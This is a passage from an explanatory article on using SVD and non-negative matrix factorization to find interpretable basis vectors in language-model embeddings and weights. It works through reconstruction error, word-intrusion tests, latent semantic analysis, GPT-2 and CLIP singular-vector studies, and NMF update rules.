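# Non-negative matrix factorization and SVD bases of embedding spaces, and why low reconstruction error does not make basis vectors interpretable

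## Embedding matrices, basis vectors and reconstruction error

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and the singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrite a large table of numbers as a product of simpler tables. Researchers apply them to embeddings, the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent words, images and other items. The embedding of one word may hold several hundred or several thousand numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning that a person could state. A factorization rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of directions, or basis vectors. Researchers hope that a basis vector will stand for something recognisable, such as first names, ships or meals. However, the methods minimise a numerical error, and specialists disagree about whether a small error gives any reason to expect recognisable directions.

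### Token tables, activations and weights

An embedding matrix X has n rows and d columns, with one row for each item. In a language model, the items are the tokens in its vocabulary: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. An input table supplies the vectors with which processing starts. The model uses an output table at the last step of a prediction, when it multiplies its final internal vector by every row to get a score for each possible next token. Rows of either table are static embeddings, because a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) examined the output tables of three openly available models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has an output table with 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, and Google's Gemma-2-2B has one with 256,000 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 590 million numbers.

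Activations are the vectors a model computes while processing an input, and they change with the context. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran sentences through the language model BERT and stacked the vectors for 100,000 token occurrences into a matrix with 768 columns. One occurrence of "shore" came from the phrase "shore up", and two others meant the land beside the sea. On a direction associated with ships and the sea, the verb scored almost zero and the two nouns scored high. A static table has only one row for "shore", so it could not have separated them. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds the same kind of matrix from the neurons within a single layer. The choice of inputs matters because the matrix cannot represent a concept that never occurs in the sample.

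Researchers also factorize weight matrices, the learned numbers a model uses to turn one internal vector into the next. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Aquin Labs, 2026) does this with Gemma-2-2B. Factorizing weights requires no inputs, but a row of a weight matrix usually corresponds to an internal coordinate of the model, so there is no ready list of words or images to inspect afterwards. The output token table is an exception because its rows correspond to tokens.

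### Codes, dictionaries and the error

Whatever the matrix, the factorization has the form

X ≈ CD.

D is the dictionary. It has k rows, and each row is a basis vector of d numbers. C has n rows and k columns, and its i-th row is the code of item i, the list of weights that say how much of each basis vector the item uses. For a single item the formula reads

xᵢ ≈ cᵢ₁d₁ + cᵢ₂d₂ + … + cᵢₖdₖ.

When Yamagiwa and colleagues rewrote 300-dimensional word embeddings in this way, the code of "ferrari" had large weights on a direction for cars and on another for Italian things. Some authors store items as columns, so they write the product in the opposite order. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write h ≈ Dz for one activation h and its code z.

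*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents several familiar methods as differing mainly in their constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of a matrix after subtracting the column means, requires orthogonal basis vectors. K-means clustering represents each item with exactly one basis vector. NMF requires all entries of C and D to be non-negative. The number of basis vectors, k, can be less than, equal to or greater than d. When k is greater than d, the dictionary is called overcomplete.

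The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original entries and the rebuilt ones:

E = ‖X − CD‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − (CD)ᵢⱼ)².

The reconstruction error E is the squared Frobenius norm of X − CD. Explained variance is 1 − E/T, where T is the summed squared deviation of the rows of X from their mean.

Take four words with two numbers each, and a dictionary that holds the single basis vector (1, 0):

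| Word | Embedding | Code | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| dog | (3, −1) | 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| car | (−3, 1) | −3 | (−3, 0) | 1 |
| bus | (−3, −1) | −3 | (−3, 0) | 1 |

The reconstruction error is 4. Both columns have a mean of zero, so T is the sum of the squared entries, 40, and explained variance is 1 − 4/40, or 90%. The basis vector (0, 1) would leave an error of 36 and explain 10% of the variance.

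The comparison with the mean is easy to overlook, and leaving it out can change a result completely. If we add 10 to every entry of the example and use a dictionary that holds only the vector (10, 10), with a weight of 1 for each word, all four rebuilt embeddings are identical. The error is 40, which is less than 5% of the summed squares (now 840), so a calculation that ignores the mean would give an explained variance above 95%, when it is actually zero. This matters particularly for NMF, because subtracting the mean would introduce negative numbers, which the method excludes, and a percentage reported for an NMF result may be relative to either the summed squares or the variation around the mean.

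Both measures also weight every row equally, whether the token is "the" or a fragment that almost never occurs. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that the same is true of the SVD of an unembedding matrix, where a direction's squared singular value measures how widely the token vectors spread along it, counting all tokens equally. The paper finds that the smallest directions matter disproportionately for prediction, so this spread is not a reliable measure of how much the model relies on a direction.

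### When a basis vector is interpretable

A basis vector is interpretable if a short description predicts which items score high on it and which do not. "Animals" works for the basis vector in the example, where cat and dog score 3 and the vehicles score −3. If the table also had rows for horse and whale, and these scored near zero, "animals" would still fit the two highest-scoring words, but it would fail as a description of the vector because it would wrongly predict high scores for horse and whale.

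Barez and colleagues give a similar example of a neuron whose value is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They also say that changing the neuron's value should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. This requirement is stricter because it concerns how a model uses a direction, which cannot be determined from scores alone.

A direction can be described by something other than a topic, such as word frequency or script. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, found one direction whose top words were "s", "and", "was", "in" and "by", and on which more frequent words scored higher. In the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita found directions dominated by Korean characters that had little meaning in common. "Very common words" and "Korean characters" are good descriptions,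 provided they don't also fit the low-scoring tokens.

The factorization returns C and D, which contain only numbers and no descriptions. If the labels "dog" and "bus" in the table above were swapped, cat and bus would score 3 while dog and car would score −3. The error would still be 4 and explained variance would still be 90%, because the calculation doesn't use the words. But "animals" would no longer fit, and no obvious description would replace it.

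Someone therefore has to look at the items, usually the top-activating inputs, which have the largest weight or projection on a given basis vector. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens on each of the 30 leading directions of each model. One Gemma direction grouped adverbs of judgement such as "ironically", "needlessly" and "inevitably". A GPT-OSS direction grouped "auditor" with "Avatar", "vamp" and the fragments "evangel", "imperson" and "sabot". Miyashita took this to be a direction for authority, legitimacy and their subversion, but another reader might have called it a mixture. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled each direction with its highest-scoring word, so one with "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top became [dishes]. Language models now do some of this reading. *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the top 10 tokens of each direction and asked whether all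 ten shared a category.

Apart from the question of how reliable such names are, they have one clear limit. Twenty tokens are less than 0.01% of Gemma's vocabulary, so a list that short gives evidence about which items score high but almost none about which do not.

### The word intrusion test and DistRatio

People are good at finding a theme in a list of words after the fact, so they tend to judge such lists generously. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the word intrusion test to make this judgement more rigorous. They applied it to topic models, which represent documents as mixtures of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked people to pick the word that did not belong. Most people pick "apple" at once from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow",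 but can only guess when given "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

The intruder must have low probability in the topic being tested, so that it is unlikely to belong there, and high probability in some other topic, so that workers don't pick it out merely because it is rare. Eight paid workers judged each set, and the score was the fraction who found the intruder, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

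The word intruder test can also be applied to embeddings, with basis vectors in place of topics. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, gave sets of five words to three annotators and then to GPT models, moving the intruder through all five positions to cancel the effect of word order. They tested the two ends of each direction separately and found that usually only one end was interpretable. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) objects that the test gives a yes or no for each dimension, although interpretability comes in degrees. Averaging over several judges, as Chang and colleagues did, partly addresses this, but the resulting fraction still measures agreement about only a few words.

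Human judges are also slow and expensive. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced them with a ratio of distances, which they named DistRatio. For each direction they took the top five words and drew an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that was also among the top 10% on some other direction. One of their sets was "poisson, parametric, markov, bayesian, stochastic" with the intruder "jodel", an aircraft maker. For each direction they divided the average distance from the intruder to the top words by the average distance among the top words, and then averaged over all d directions:

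DistRatio = (1/d) Σₐ InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a).

In the four-word example, with two top words instead of five, cat and dog lie 2 apart. The intruder "car" lies 6 from cat and about 6.3 from dog, so the ratio for that one direction is about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean the intruder was as close to the top words as they were to each other. Ratios for real embeddings are much closer to 1. Sun and colleagues reported 1.07 to 1.12 for three standard word embeddings, 1.39 for their own version with mostly zero entries, and 1.55 for an older method that produced many zeros and no negative entries.

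Unlike the human test, DistRatio has the weakness that it is calculated only from the positions of the vectors, not from the words. Swapping "dog" and "bus" again leaves the ratio at 3.1, but a person shown "cat" and "bus" with the intruder "car" would have little reason to choose "car". A high DistRatio is evidence that the top items are close together in the embedding space, but it is evidence of shared meaning only to the extent that closeness in that space tracks meaning. Scores from different studies are also not directly comparable. Oyama and colleagues drew 100 intruders per direction and kept the one with the largest average distance, which raises the score.

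### Four criteria for a good basis

Proposals for choosing a basis follow four criteria: variance, non-negativity, independence and sparsity. PCA and the SVD choose the directions along which the items vary most. NMF requires non-negative values, so every item is a sum of parts that can add but never cancel. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are as statistically independent as possible. Sparse methods represent each item with only a few basis vectors, often from an overcomplete dictionary. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to reconstruct activations in this way. Barez and colleagues treat each criterion as an assumption about the data that may not hold for a given model.

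Supporters of all four have a fair argument for wanting a small error. The labels of a real embedding matrix aren't shuffled, and training on text gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so the patterns that account for most of the numbers ought to be patterns of the language. A dictionary with a large error also leaves out much of what the embeddings contain, however readable it is. But the error measures only how accurate the whole product CD is, so it can be small even when no individual row of D is interpretable.

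Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in topic models. Of the three kinds they compared, the correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics did worst in the word intrusion test. They measured fit by the probability of held-out text, not by squared error, so the result applies to embeddings only by analogy. Still, it shows that a model can fit better than others and have less interpretable topics. Supporters of the four criteria disagree about how far a small reconstruction error is evidence that the basis vectors mean anything.

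## The case for variance: bases from the singular value decomposition

For any k, the first k singular vectors give the smallest reconstruction error that k basis vectors can achieve. If low error were enough to make basis vectors interpretable, singular vectors would be the easiest to interpret. Researchers have found that some singular vectors of document collections, token tables and model weights are strikingly interpretable, but many are not.

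### Computing the decomposition

The SVD writes an embedding matrix X, with n rows and d columns, as

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are the basis vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order. The columns of U also have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and each has one entry per item. In terms of codes and dictionaries, C is UΣ and D is Vᵀ. Multiplying out gives

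X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where r is the rank of X, the number of independent directions among its rows.

The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* gives a construction that needs only basic calculus. For a unit vector v, the product Xv lists the projections of all the items on v. The first basis vector, v₁, is the unit vector that makes Xv longest. The length of Xv₁ is the first singular value, σ₁, and u₁ is Xv₁/σ₁. The same search among the unit vectors perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂, and the process continues until Xv is zero for every remaining v. The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are also perpendicular. If u₁ and u₂ were not, turning v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would lengthen Xv₁, which is already as long as possible. The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on can also be found as eigenvectors of XᵀX, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

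For the table of cat, dog, car and bus, XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values are therefore 6 and 2, and the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dropping the second term leaves an error of 2² = 4, as in the table.

The same rule holds for any matrix. Keeping the first k terms gives the truncated SVD, and its reconstruction error is the sum of the discarded squared singular values:

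E = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵣ.

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank k comes closer to X. Any k basis vectors confine the rebuilt embeddings to a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the best approximation within a subspace is to project every row onto it. The total squared length of the projected rows is p₁σ₁² + p₂σ₂² + … + pᵣσᵣ², where pᵢ is the squared length of the projection of vᵢ onto the subspace. Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most k. The sum is therefore largest, and the error smallest, when p₁ to pₖ are 1 and the rest are 0, which happens when the subspace contains v₁ to vₖ. The error depends only on the subspace, so any other basis of the same subspace gives the same error.

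### Centering and the first direction

Whether the mean is subtracted first makes a large difference to v₁. For any unit vector v,

‖Xv‖² = n(μ·v)² + ‖X̃v‖²,

where μ is the mean of the rows and X̃ is X with μ subtracted from every row. The last term measures how widely the items spread along v. The term before it measures only how closely v points towards the mean, and when the mean is long it dominates.

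Adding 10 to every entry of the four-word table changes the first singular vector to about (0.72, 0.69), which is almost the direction of the mean and accounts for 98% of the summed squares. All four words have scores between 11 and 17 on this vector, so it mostly captures what they have in common. PCA subtracts the mean first, so its first direction for the same table is still (1, 0).

Subtracting the mean from a large table of word counts turns millions of zeros into non-zero numbers, so the table takes more memory and computation. *Principal Word Vectors* (2020) avoids this with a modified randomised SVD, which estimates the singular vectors of the centered matrix without doing the subtraction.

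Real word embeddings do have large means. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the mean of the word2vec vectors had a length of 0.69, while the vectors themselves had an average length of 2.04. For GloVe, the figures were 3.15 and 8.30. After centering, the scores on the first two PCA directions still tracked how often each word occurs in text, so the basis was not purely topical.

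Mu and Viswanath deleted the largest directions, which the SVD is normally used to keep. They removed the mean and the top three directions from word2vec, and the mean and the top two from GloVe. They then compared the similarity of the vectors with human ratings on seven sets of word pairs. Agreement improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons, although some gains were tiny, and fell from 77.0 to 74.4 in the other. So the directions that did most to reduce the error mostly interfered with judging similarity of meaning. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) objects that frequency is useful in other tasks, such as telling words like "the" from content words in a search engine, and cites evidence that removing the top directions does not always help.

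Miyashita applied the SVD to output token tables without centering them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the first singular value was 135.4 and the second 22.9, so the first direction accounted for 35 times as much of the sum of squares as the second. The ratio was about 15 for Gemma-2-2B and less than 4 for GPT-OSS-120B. The top tokens along the first GPT-OSS direction were punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to". Gemma's were English spellings from before the nineteenth century, with the long s that looks like an f. Miyashita concludes that Google trained Gemma on a large amount of digitised old print. But a direction close to the mean ranks tokens by the size of a component that nearly all tokens share, and rare tokens could rank highest for reasons that have little to do with how much old print was in the training data.

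### Why large directions might be meaningful

The SVD is useful even if its first direction is not a topic. For any given number of directions, no other basis gives a lower squared reconstruction error. It is also quick to compute. Miyashita's analysis took five lines of code and ran in minutes on one graphics processor. The method has no random starting point, so two people who factorize the same matrix get the same basis apart from signs, unless some singular values are equal or nearly so. The directions are ordered by singular value, and the best ten are the first ten of the best hundred, so a researcher can start with the largest and stop at any point without recomputing.

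The size of a direction's singular value may also indicate how useful the direction is to the model. A layer that multiplies an embedding by a weight matrix can distinguish two items only by the directions in which they differ. Where items differ widely, modest weights can produce a large effect that a little noise will not hide. Training would also have little reason to spread the whole vocabulary along a direction that never helped prediction. This argument is plausible for word frequency, which is very useful for predicting the next word. It shows less about whether a direction will have a recognisable topic. Usefulness also does not simply follow size, since the smallest singular directions of an output table have been found to matter disproportionately for prediction.

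### Latent semantic analysis

The hope that leading singular vectors capture meaning goes back to work on document search. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted to find relevant documents that used different words from the query. They built a table of word counts with a row for each term and a column for each document, and kept about 100 leading components of its SVD. This gave every term and document a position in the same space. The program placed each query at the weighted average of its words' positions and returned the documents whose vectors had the most similar directions.

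Deerwester and colleagues gave a small example using the titles of nine technical memos, five on human-computer interaction and four on the mathematics of graphs. For the query "human computer interaction", word matching found three of the five relevant titles. The other two shared no indexed word with the query, but in a two-dimensional SVD space all five lay close to it and the four graph titles did not. They said they had chosen the titles so that two dimensions would work well.

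On 1,033 medical abstracts, the average precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) was 0.51 with the SVD and 0.45 with plain word matching. On 1,460 information science abstracts, both scored 0.11, while a rival system that reduced words to their stems scored 0.14.

Deerwester and colleagues called the SVD directions "artificial concepts" but wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors." Their search method used only distances between points, which depend on the subspace but not on the basis chosen to describe it. They also didn't aim for the smallest possible error, because they regarded the original word counts as unreliable and hoped that discarding small directions would remove noise. They therefore chose the number of directions by how well the search worked, not by explained variance. On the medical abstracts, precision doubled as the number of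 directions rose from 10 to 100. Latent semantic analysis is thus good evidence that a truncated SVD can preserve similarity of meaning, but almost no evidence that a single singular vector has a meaning of its own.

### Reading GPT-2's weights

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to interpret individual singular vectors. They worked with GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and factorized its weight matrices instead of its token table. Some of these matrices belong to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the others belong to multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token's vector separately. For each attention head, the researchers used the matrix that determines what the head adds to a token's internal vector.

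To connect these matrices with words, the researchers took the singular vectors with as many coordinates as a token embedding, multiplied them by the token embedding table to score every token, and read the highest-scoring tokens. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for different singular vectors were words for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices produced no such groups. The first singular vector was usually an exception, and its top tokens were only very common or very rare ones.

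They judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors interpretable in the later blocks, but most were not interpretable in the early blocks. For the MLP input matrices of GPT-2 medium, they labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme and rejected it if it clearly mixed several. They also had GPT-3 propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check its answers. By this automated count, the interpretable share rose from 40 to 50% in early blocks to 80 to 90% in late ones.

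The hand count and the GPT-3 count differed on how interpretability changes with the size of the singular value. In the hand count, the first direction was hard to interpret, the next ones were the clearest, and the share of interpretable directions then declined. In the GPT-3 count, the share stayed at 70 to 80% through the thirtieth direction. The researchers noticed that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for lists that had none, and the second prompt only partly corrected this, so invented themes may partly explain why the share did not decline.

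The researchers also tested singular directions by deleting them, subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a weight matrix to remove one direction and leave the others unchanged. After they removed a direction associated with fire, the model was much less likely to complete a suitable prompt with "fire" than after they removed other directions from the same head. Deleting a single direction seldom changed the model's overall behaviour, because other parts of the network carried similar information. *Beyond Components* (2025) extended the approach by adding a constant to each input, so that the SVD also covers the bias terms in attention and MLP layers.

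None of these percentages describes an embedding matrix. The SVD of a weight matrix finds the directions that the matrix stretches most, and these need not be the directions along which tokens vary most. An attention matrix in GPT-2 medium also has only 64 singular vectors to interpret, while a token embedding table has about a thousand and has to represent the whole vocabulary. One commenter on the Conjecture work had the impression, not based on a count, that the first PCA directions of the token embeddings were interpretable but that later ones quickly became less so. The commenter suggested that a model may store more concepts than the table has directions. Miyashita's lists partly fit this pattern. Most of Qwen's 30 leading directions mixed tokens from unrelated languages and subjects, but the tokens listed for GPT-OSS's twenty-sixth direction were all numbers.

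### Evidence from attention scores

Singular vectors in attention heads may be readable for a reason. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the matrix with which a head scores how much one token should attend to another. They began with a small artificial model in which they knew the direction of every feature (a property that a token could have). It had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained its attention head to respond when one token had feature A and the other had feature B. After training, the scoring matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along A and B. Training also moved the feature directions so that A and B were perpendicular to all the others. In a larger run with 20 such pairs, all 40 features lined up with singular vectors.

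Franco and colleagues also proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. When they made the spread as uneven as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75, where 1 means the same direction.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in real models, so the researchers tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. In the language model Pythia-160M, between one and four usually did, and the effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors. This supports the SVD basis over other bases of the same space. But the largest contributions often came from the directions with the smallest singular values, which is evidence against judging a direction's importance by its singular value.

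### Naming CLIP's singular vectors

A reader given a list of tokens still has to find the theme. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, made this step explicit for CLIP. CLIP represents images and captions in one shared space, so they could compare a singular vector directly with the embeddings of short phrases. For each attention head in the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP image model, they factorized the matrix that determines what the head adds to the image's internal vector. With 16 heads per layer and 64 singular vectors per head, this gave 4,096 directions. The candidate phrases came from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million concepts in many languages.

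Their algorithm describes a singular vector as a sum of a few phrases with non-negative weights. It starts with the most similar phrase, finds the best weight and subtracts the result. It then looks for a phrase that resembles what is left over, recalculates all the weights and repeats. Standard versions of this procedure consider only how much each phrase reduces the remaining error. Gentile and colleagues added a bonus for phrases similar to those already chosen:

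score = similarity to the remainder + λ × average similarity to the chosen phrases.

The phrases for one vector in the last layer were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two similar ones. Those for a vector in an earlier layer were "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos", "two combatants" and "two credit cards", which are fairly convincing evidence that the vector represents the number two.

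Gentile and colleagues compared the algorithms by measuring how closely each set of phrases rebuilt the singular vector and having GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how well the phrases belonged together. With λ set to zero, the phrases rebuilt the vectors well but were often unrelated. Simply taking the most similar phrases gave coherent sets that rebuilt the vectors poorly. The new algorithm fell between the two. The more accurate description was often harder to understand, and part of the coherence in the published descriptions comes from an algorithm that rewards it. Even 50 phrases could not fully rebuild every vector. Gentile and colleagues suspect that the remainder is meaningless noise, but it could also be something the model uses that ConceptNet has no phrase for.

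To check the descriptions further, they searched a collection of 12 million images for the ones that best matched each singular vector. An image-reading model judged that these images generally fitted the descriptions, most of all in the last layer. As a second check, they edited CLIP for Waterbirds, a test in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. GPT-5-mini read the phrases for all 4,096 directions and picked out the directions related to backgrounds or locations, and they set the singular values of those directions to zero.

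| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is better evidence than a plausible list of phrases, because the descriptions were fixed before the edit and correctly predicted its effect. However, it supports the descriptions as a group, not each one individually. Removing whole heads, which an earlier method had labelled from their responses to images, gave most of the same benefit. Working with single directions added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points on the worst group. Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling singular values for a particular task raised accuracy by at most one point on three sets of images. For unsafe image queries, suppressing unsafe directions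 raised the retrieval of safe captions from 38.9% to 40.4%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 62.3%.

### Perpendicular directions with two ends

The SVD returns perpendicular basis vectors whatever the data look like. Suppose a table holds ten kinds of fish, all at (1, 0), and ten metals, all at (0.6, 0.8). These two directions are not perpendicular, so they can't both be singular vectors. The uncentered SVD gives (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between them, and (0.45, −0.89). The two vectors reconstruct the table exactly. But every fish and every metal scores 0.89 on the first vector, so its top items are an even mixture of two clearly separate groups.

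Some of CLIP's singular vectors look like results of this kind. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* lists one whose phrases include "shirt arm" and "nest table", and another that combines "comforting drink" with "stainless iron". In that second vector's head, two other directions both have descriptions about leather, even though they are perpendicular. In the artificial model of Franco and colleagues, training made the relevant features perpendicular and the SVD then found them, which partly answers the objection. But those were only the features that one head had to detect. It is a much stronger assumption that the concepts of an entire vocabulary are perpendicular, because so many of them are related.

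Singular vectors also have two ends. In the fish and metals table, fish score 0.45 on the second vector and metals score −0.45, so the vector needs one name for high scores and another for low ones. The two ends are sometimes natural opposites, but often they are not. In a late attention head of GPT-2, the Conjecture researchers found fire at one end of a direction and ice at the other, and removing an ice direction made "fire" a more likely completion.

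Which end counts as positive is arbitrary, because changing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix the same. Miyashita nevertheless listed only the tokens with the highest scores, so each list describes whichever end the software happened to return as positive. The phrases that Gentile and colleagues found have the same limitation, because their weights cannot be negative. A head adds vᵢ to its output when its input has a positive score on uᵢ and subtracts vᵢ when the score is negative, but these descriptions cover only the first case. Reading both ends would fix the omission, but a basis vector would then have two names, and some words would have a negative amount of fire, which is hard to understand as part of their meaning.

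## The case for non-negativity: bases from non-negative matrix factorization

NMF allows no negative amounts, so a word can contain some of a basis vector such as "fire" or none of it. Each basis vector therefore has only one end and needs only one name. The SVD gives the smallest reconstruction error possible with k basis vectors, so NMF can at best equal it and usually does worse. Researchers who choose NMF accept a larger error in the hope of getting basis vectors that are easier to interpret.

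### The multiplicative updates

For a table X without negative entries, NMF looks for a code matrix C and a dictionary D that minimise

‖X − CD‖², with every entry of C and D at least zero.

Unlike the SVD, which can be computed from eigenvectors, this problem cannot be solved by direct calculation. Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is sure to find the best answer in a reasonable time for every table. Solving for one matrix while the other stays fixed is much easier, and many algorithms alternate between the two.

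The best-known algorithm dates from 2000, when Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two simple update rules, one for squared error and one for a different measure of fit. The rule for squared error starts from positive numbers and repeats two steps:

C ← C ⊙ (XDᵀ) / (CDDᵀ)

D ← D ⊙ (CᵀX) / (CᵀCD)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. Each ratio compares the data with the current reconstruction, so an entry grows when the reconstruction is too small (a ratio above 1) and shrinks when it is too large. No entry can become negative, because the rule only multiplies non-negative numbers, but an entry that reaches zero stays at zero.

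The rule is a form of gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step would subtract a multiple of CᵀCD − CᵀX from D, which could make some entries negative. If the step size for each entry is D/(CᵀCD), the step simply multiplies each entry of D by the corresponding entry of CᵀX/(CᵀCD). Lee and Seung proved that this update never increases the error. Their proof uses a simpler function that equals the error at the current point and is never below it elsewhere, so moving to the lowest point of that function cannot increase the error.

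Take a table that counts how often three words occur near three others:

| Word | Near "water" | Near "fish" | Near "metal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| trout | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| steel | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| hook | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the two basis vectors start as (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and every weight starts as 1. Each word's rebuilt row is then (3, 3, 3), and the error is 33. The update to trout's weight on the first basis vector uses two dot products with that vector. Trout's actual row gives 2×2 + 2×2 + 0×1 = 8, and its rebuilt row gives 3×2 + 3×2 + 3×1 = 15, so the weight falls from 1 to 8/15, or 0.53. The same calculation for the other weights gives codes of (0.53, 0.33) for trout, (0.13, 0.33) for steel and (0.67, 0.67) for hook, and the error drops to 4.32. Updating the dictionary then changes the first basis vector to (2.22, 2.22, 0.77), happens to leave the second unchanged, and lowers the error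 to 4.00.

That completes one iteration. With further iterations, the error approaches zero and the basis vectors approach multiples of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One then represents fishing waters and the other metal, and the vector for "hook" is the sum of the two.

### Parts that cannot cancel

Two singular vectors, (0.63, 0.63, 0.46) and (0.33, 0.33, −0.89), also rebuild this table exactly. Trout is 2.51 times the first plus 1.30 times the second. In that sum, the metal contributions are 1.15 and −1.15, which cancel. Both vectors used to describe trout therefore have a metal component, even though trout has nothing to do with metal.

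NMF cannot do this. Trout has a zero in the metal column, so in an exact factorization no basis vector that trout uses can contain any metal. More generally, whatever a basis vector contains remains in the reconstruction of every item that uses it, because no other vector can subtract it. Lee and Seung made this argument in a 1999 article, *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. They factorized photographs of faces and obtained basis vectors that resembled eyes, noses and other pieces of a face. They explained that NMF can only add basis vectors together, so it has to build each face from its parts.

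The argument works best when the data contain many true zeros. If every entry is well above zero, basis vectors can overlap heavily without anything needing to cancel. A part is only a group of features that tend to occur together, and it may not match a concept. "Water" and "fish" have identical columns in the table, so NMF cannot separate them. The table is a favourable case because trout and steel each consist of a single part. Barez and colleagues note that with such pure examples the solution is unique apart from scale. Without them, different sets of parts may fit equally well.

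### Remedies for negative numbers

Embeddings contain negative numbers, and the closest a product of non-negative matrices can get to a negative number is zero. The squared error is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the negative entries. In the earlier table of cat, dog, car and bus, this minimum is 20, while the sum of squares of all entries is 40. The best reconstruction of bus, at (−3, −1), is (0, 0).

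The simplest remedy is to replace the negative numbers with zeros. Ecco's *NMF*, a tool for examining neurons in language models, does this before factorizing GPT-2's activations. This loses little information because GPT-2's activation function produces only small negative values. In an embedding table with as many large negative numbers as large positive ones, the same step would discard about half the data.

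Subtracting the minimum of each dimension keeps all the differences between items. The four words become cat (6, 2), dog (6, 0), car (0, 2) and bus (0, 0), and the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild them exactly. But the subtraction moves the zero point, so the first basis vector now stands for animals, and vehicles are items that lack it. If the first column had the opposite sign, that basis vector would stand for vehicles instead. In a trained embedding the sign of a column is often arbitrary, so which group gets the basis vector is arbitrary too. The minimum also depends on a single item. One odd token with a value of −30 would raise every other token by 30 in that dimension, and the factorization would mostly have to rebuild that shared offset.

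Older word embeddings summarise counts of which words occur near which others. Counts are never negative, so it is possible to factorize them instead of the embedding. Researchers usually convert them first to positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

PPMI(w, f) = max(0, log [p(w, f) / (p(w) p(f))]),

where p(w, f) is the share of all observations in which word w occurs with context f. The value is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Replacing negative logarithms with zero discards the information that some words avoid each other. A more important change is that the resulting basis describes a collection of text and not the embedding that a model uses. Token tables such as Gemma's did not come from a table of counts, so this remedy is not available for them.

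Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, factorize similarities between items instead. They look for a single non-negative matrix W with

S ≈ WWᵀ,

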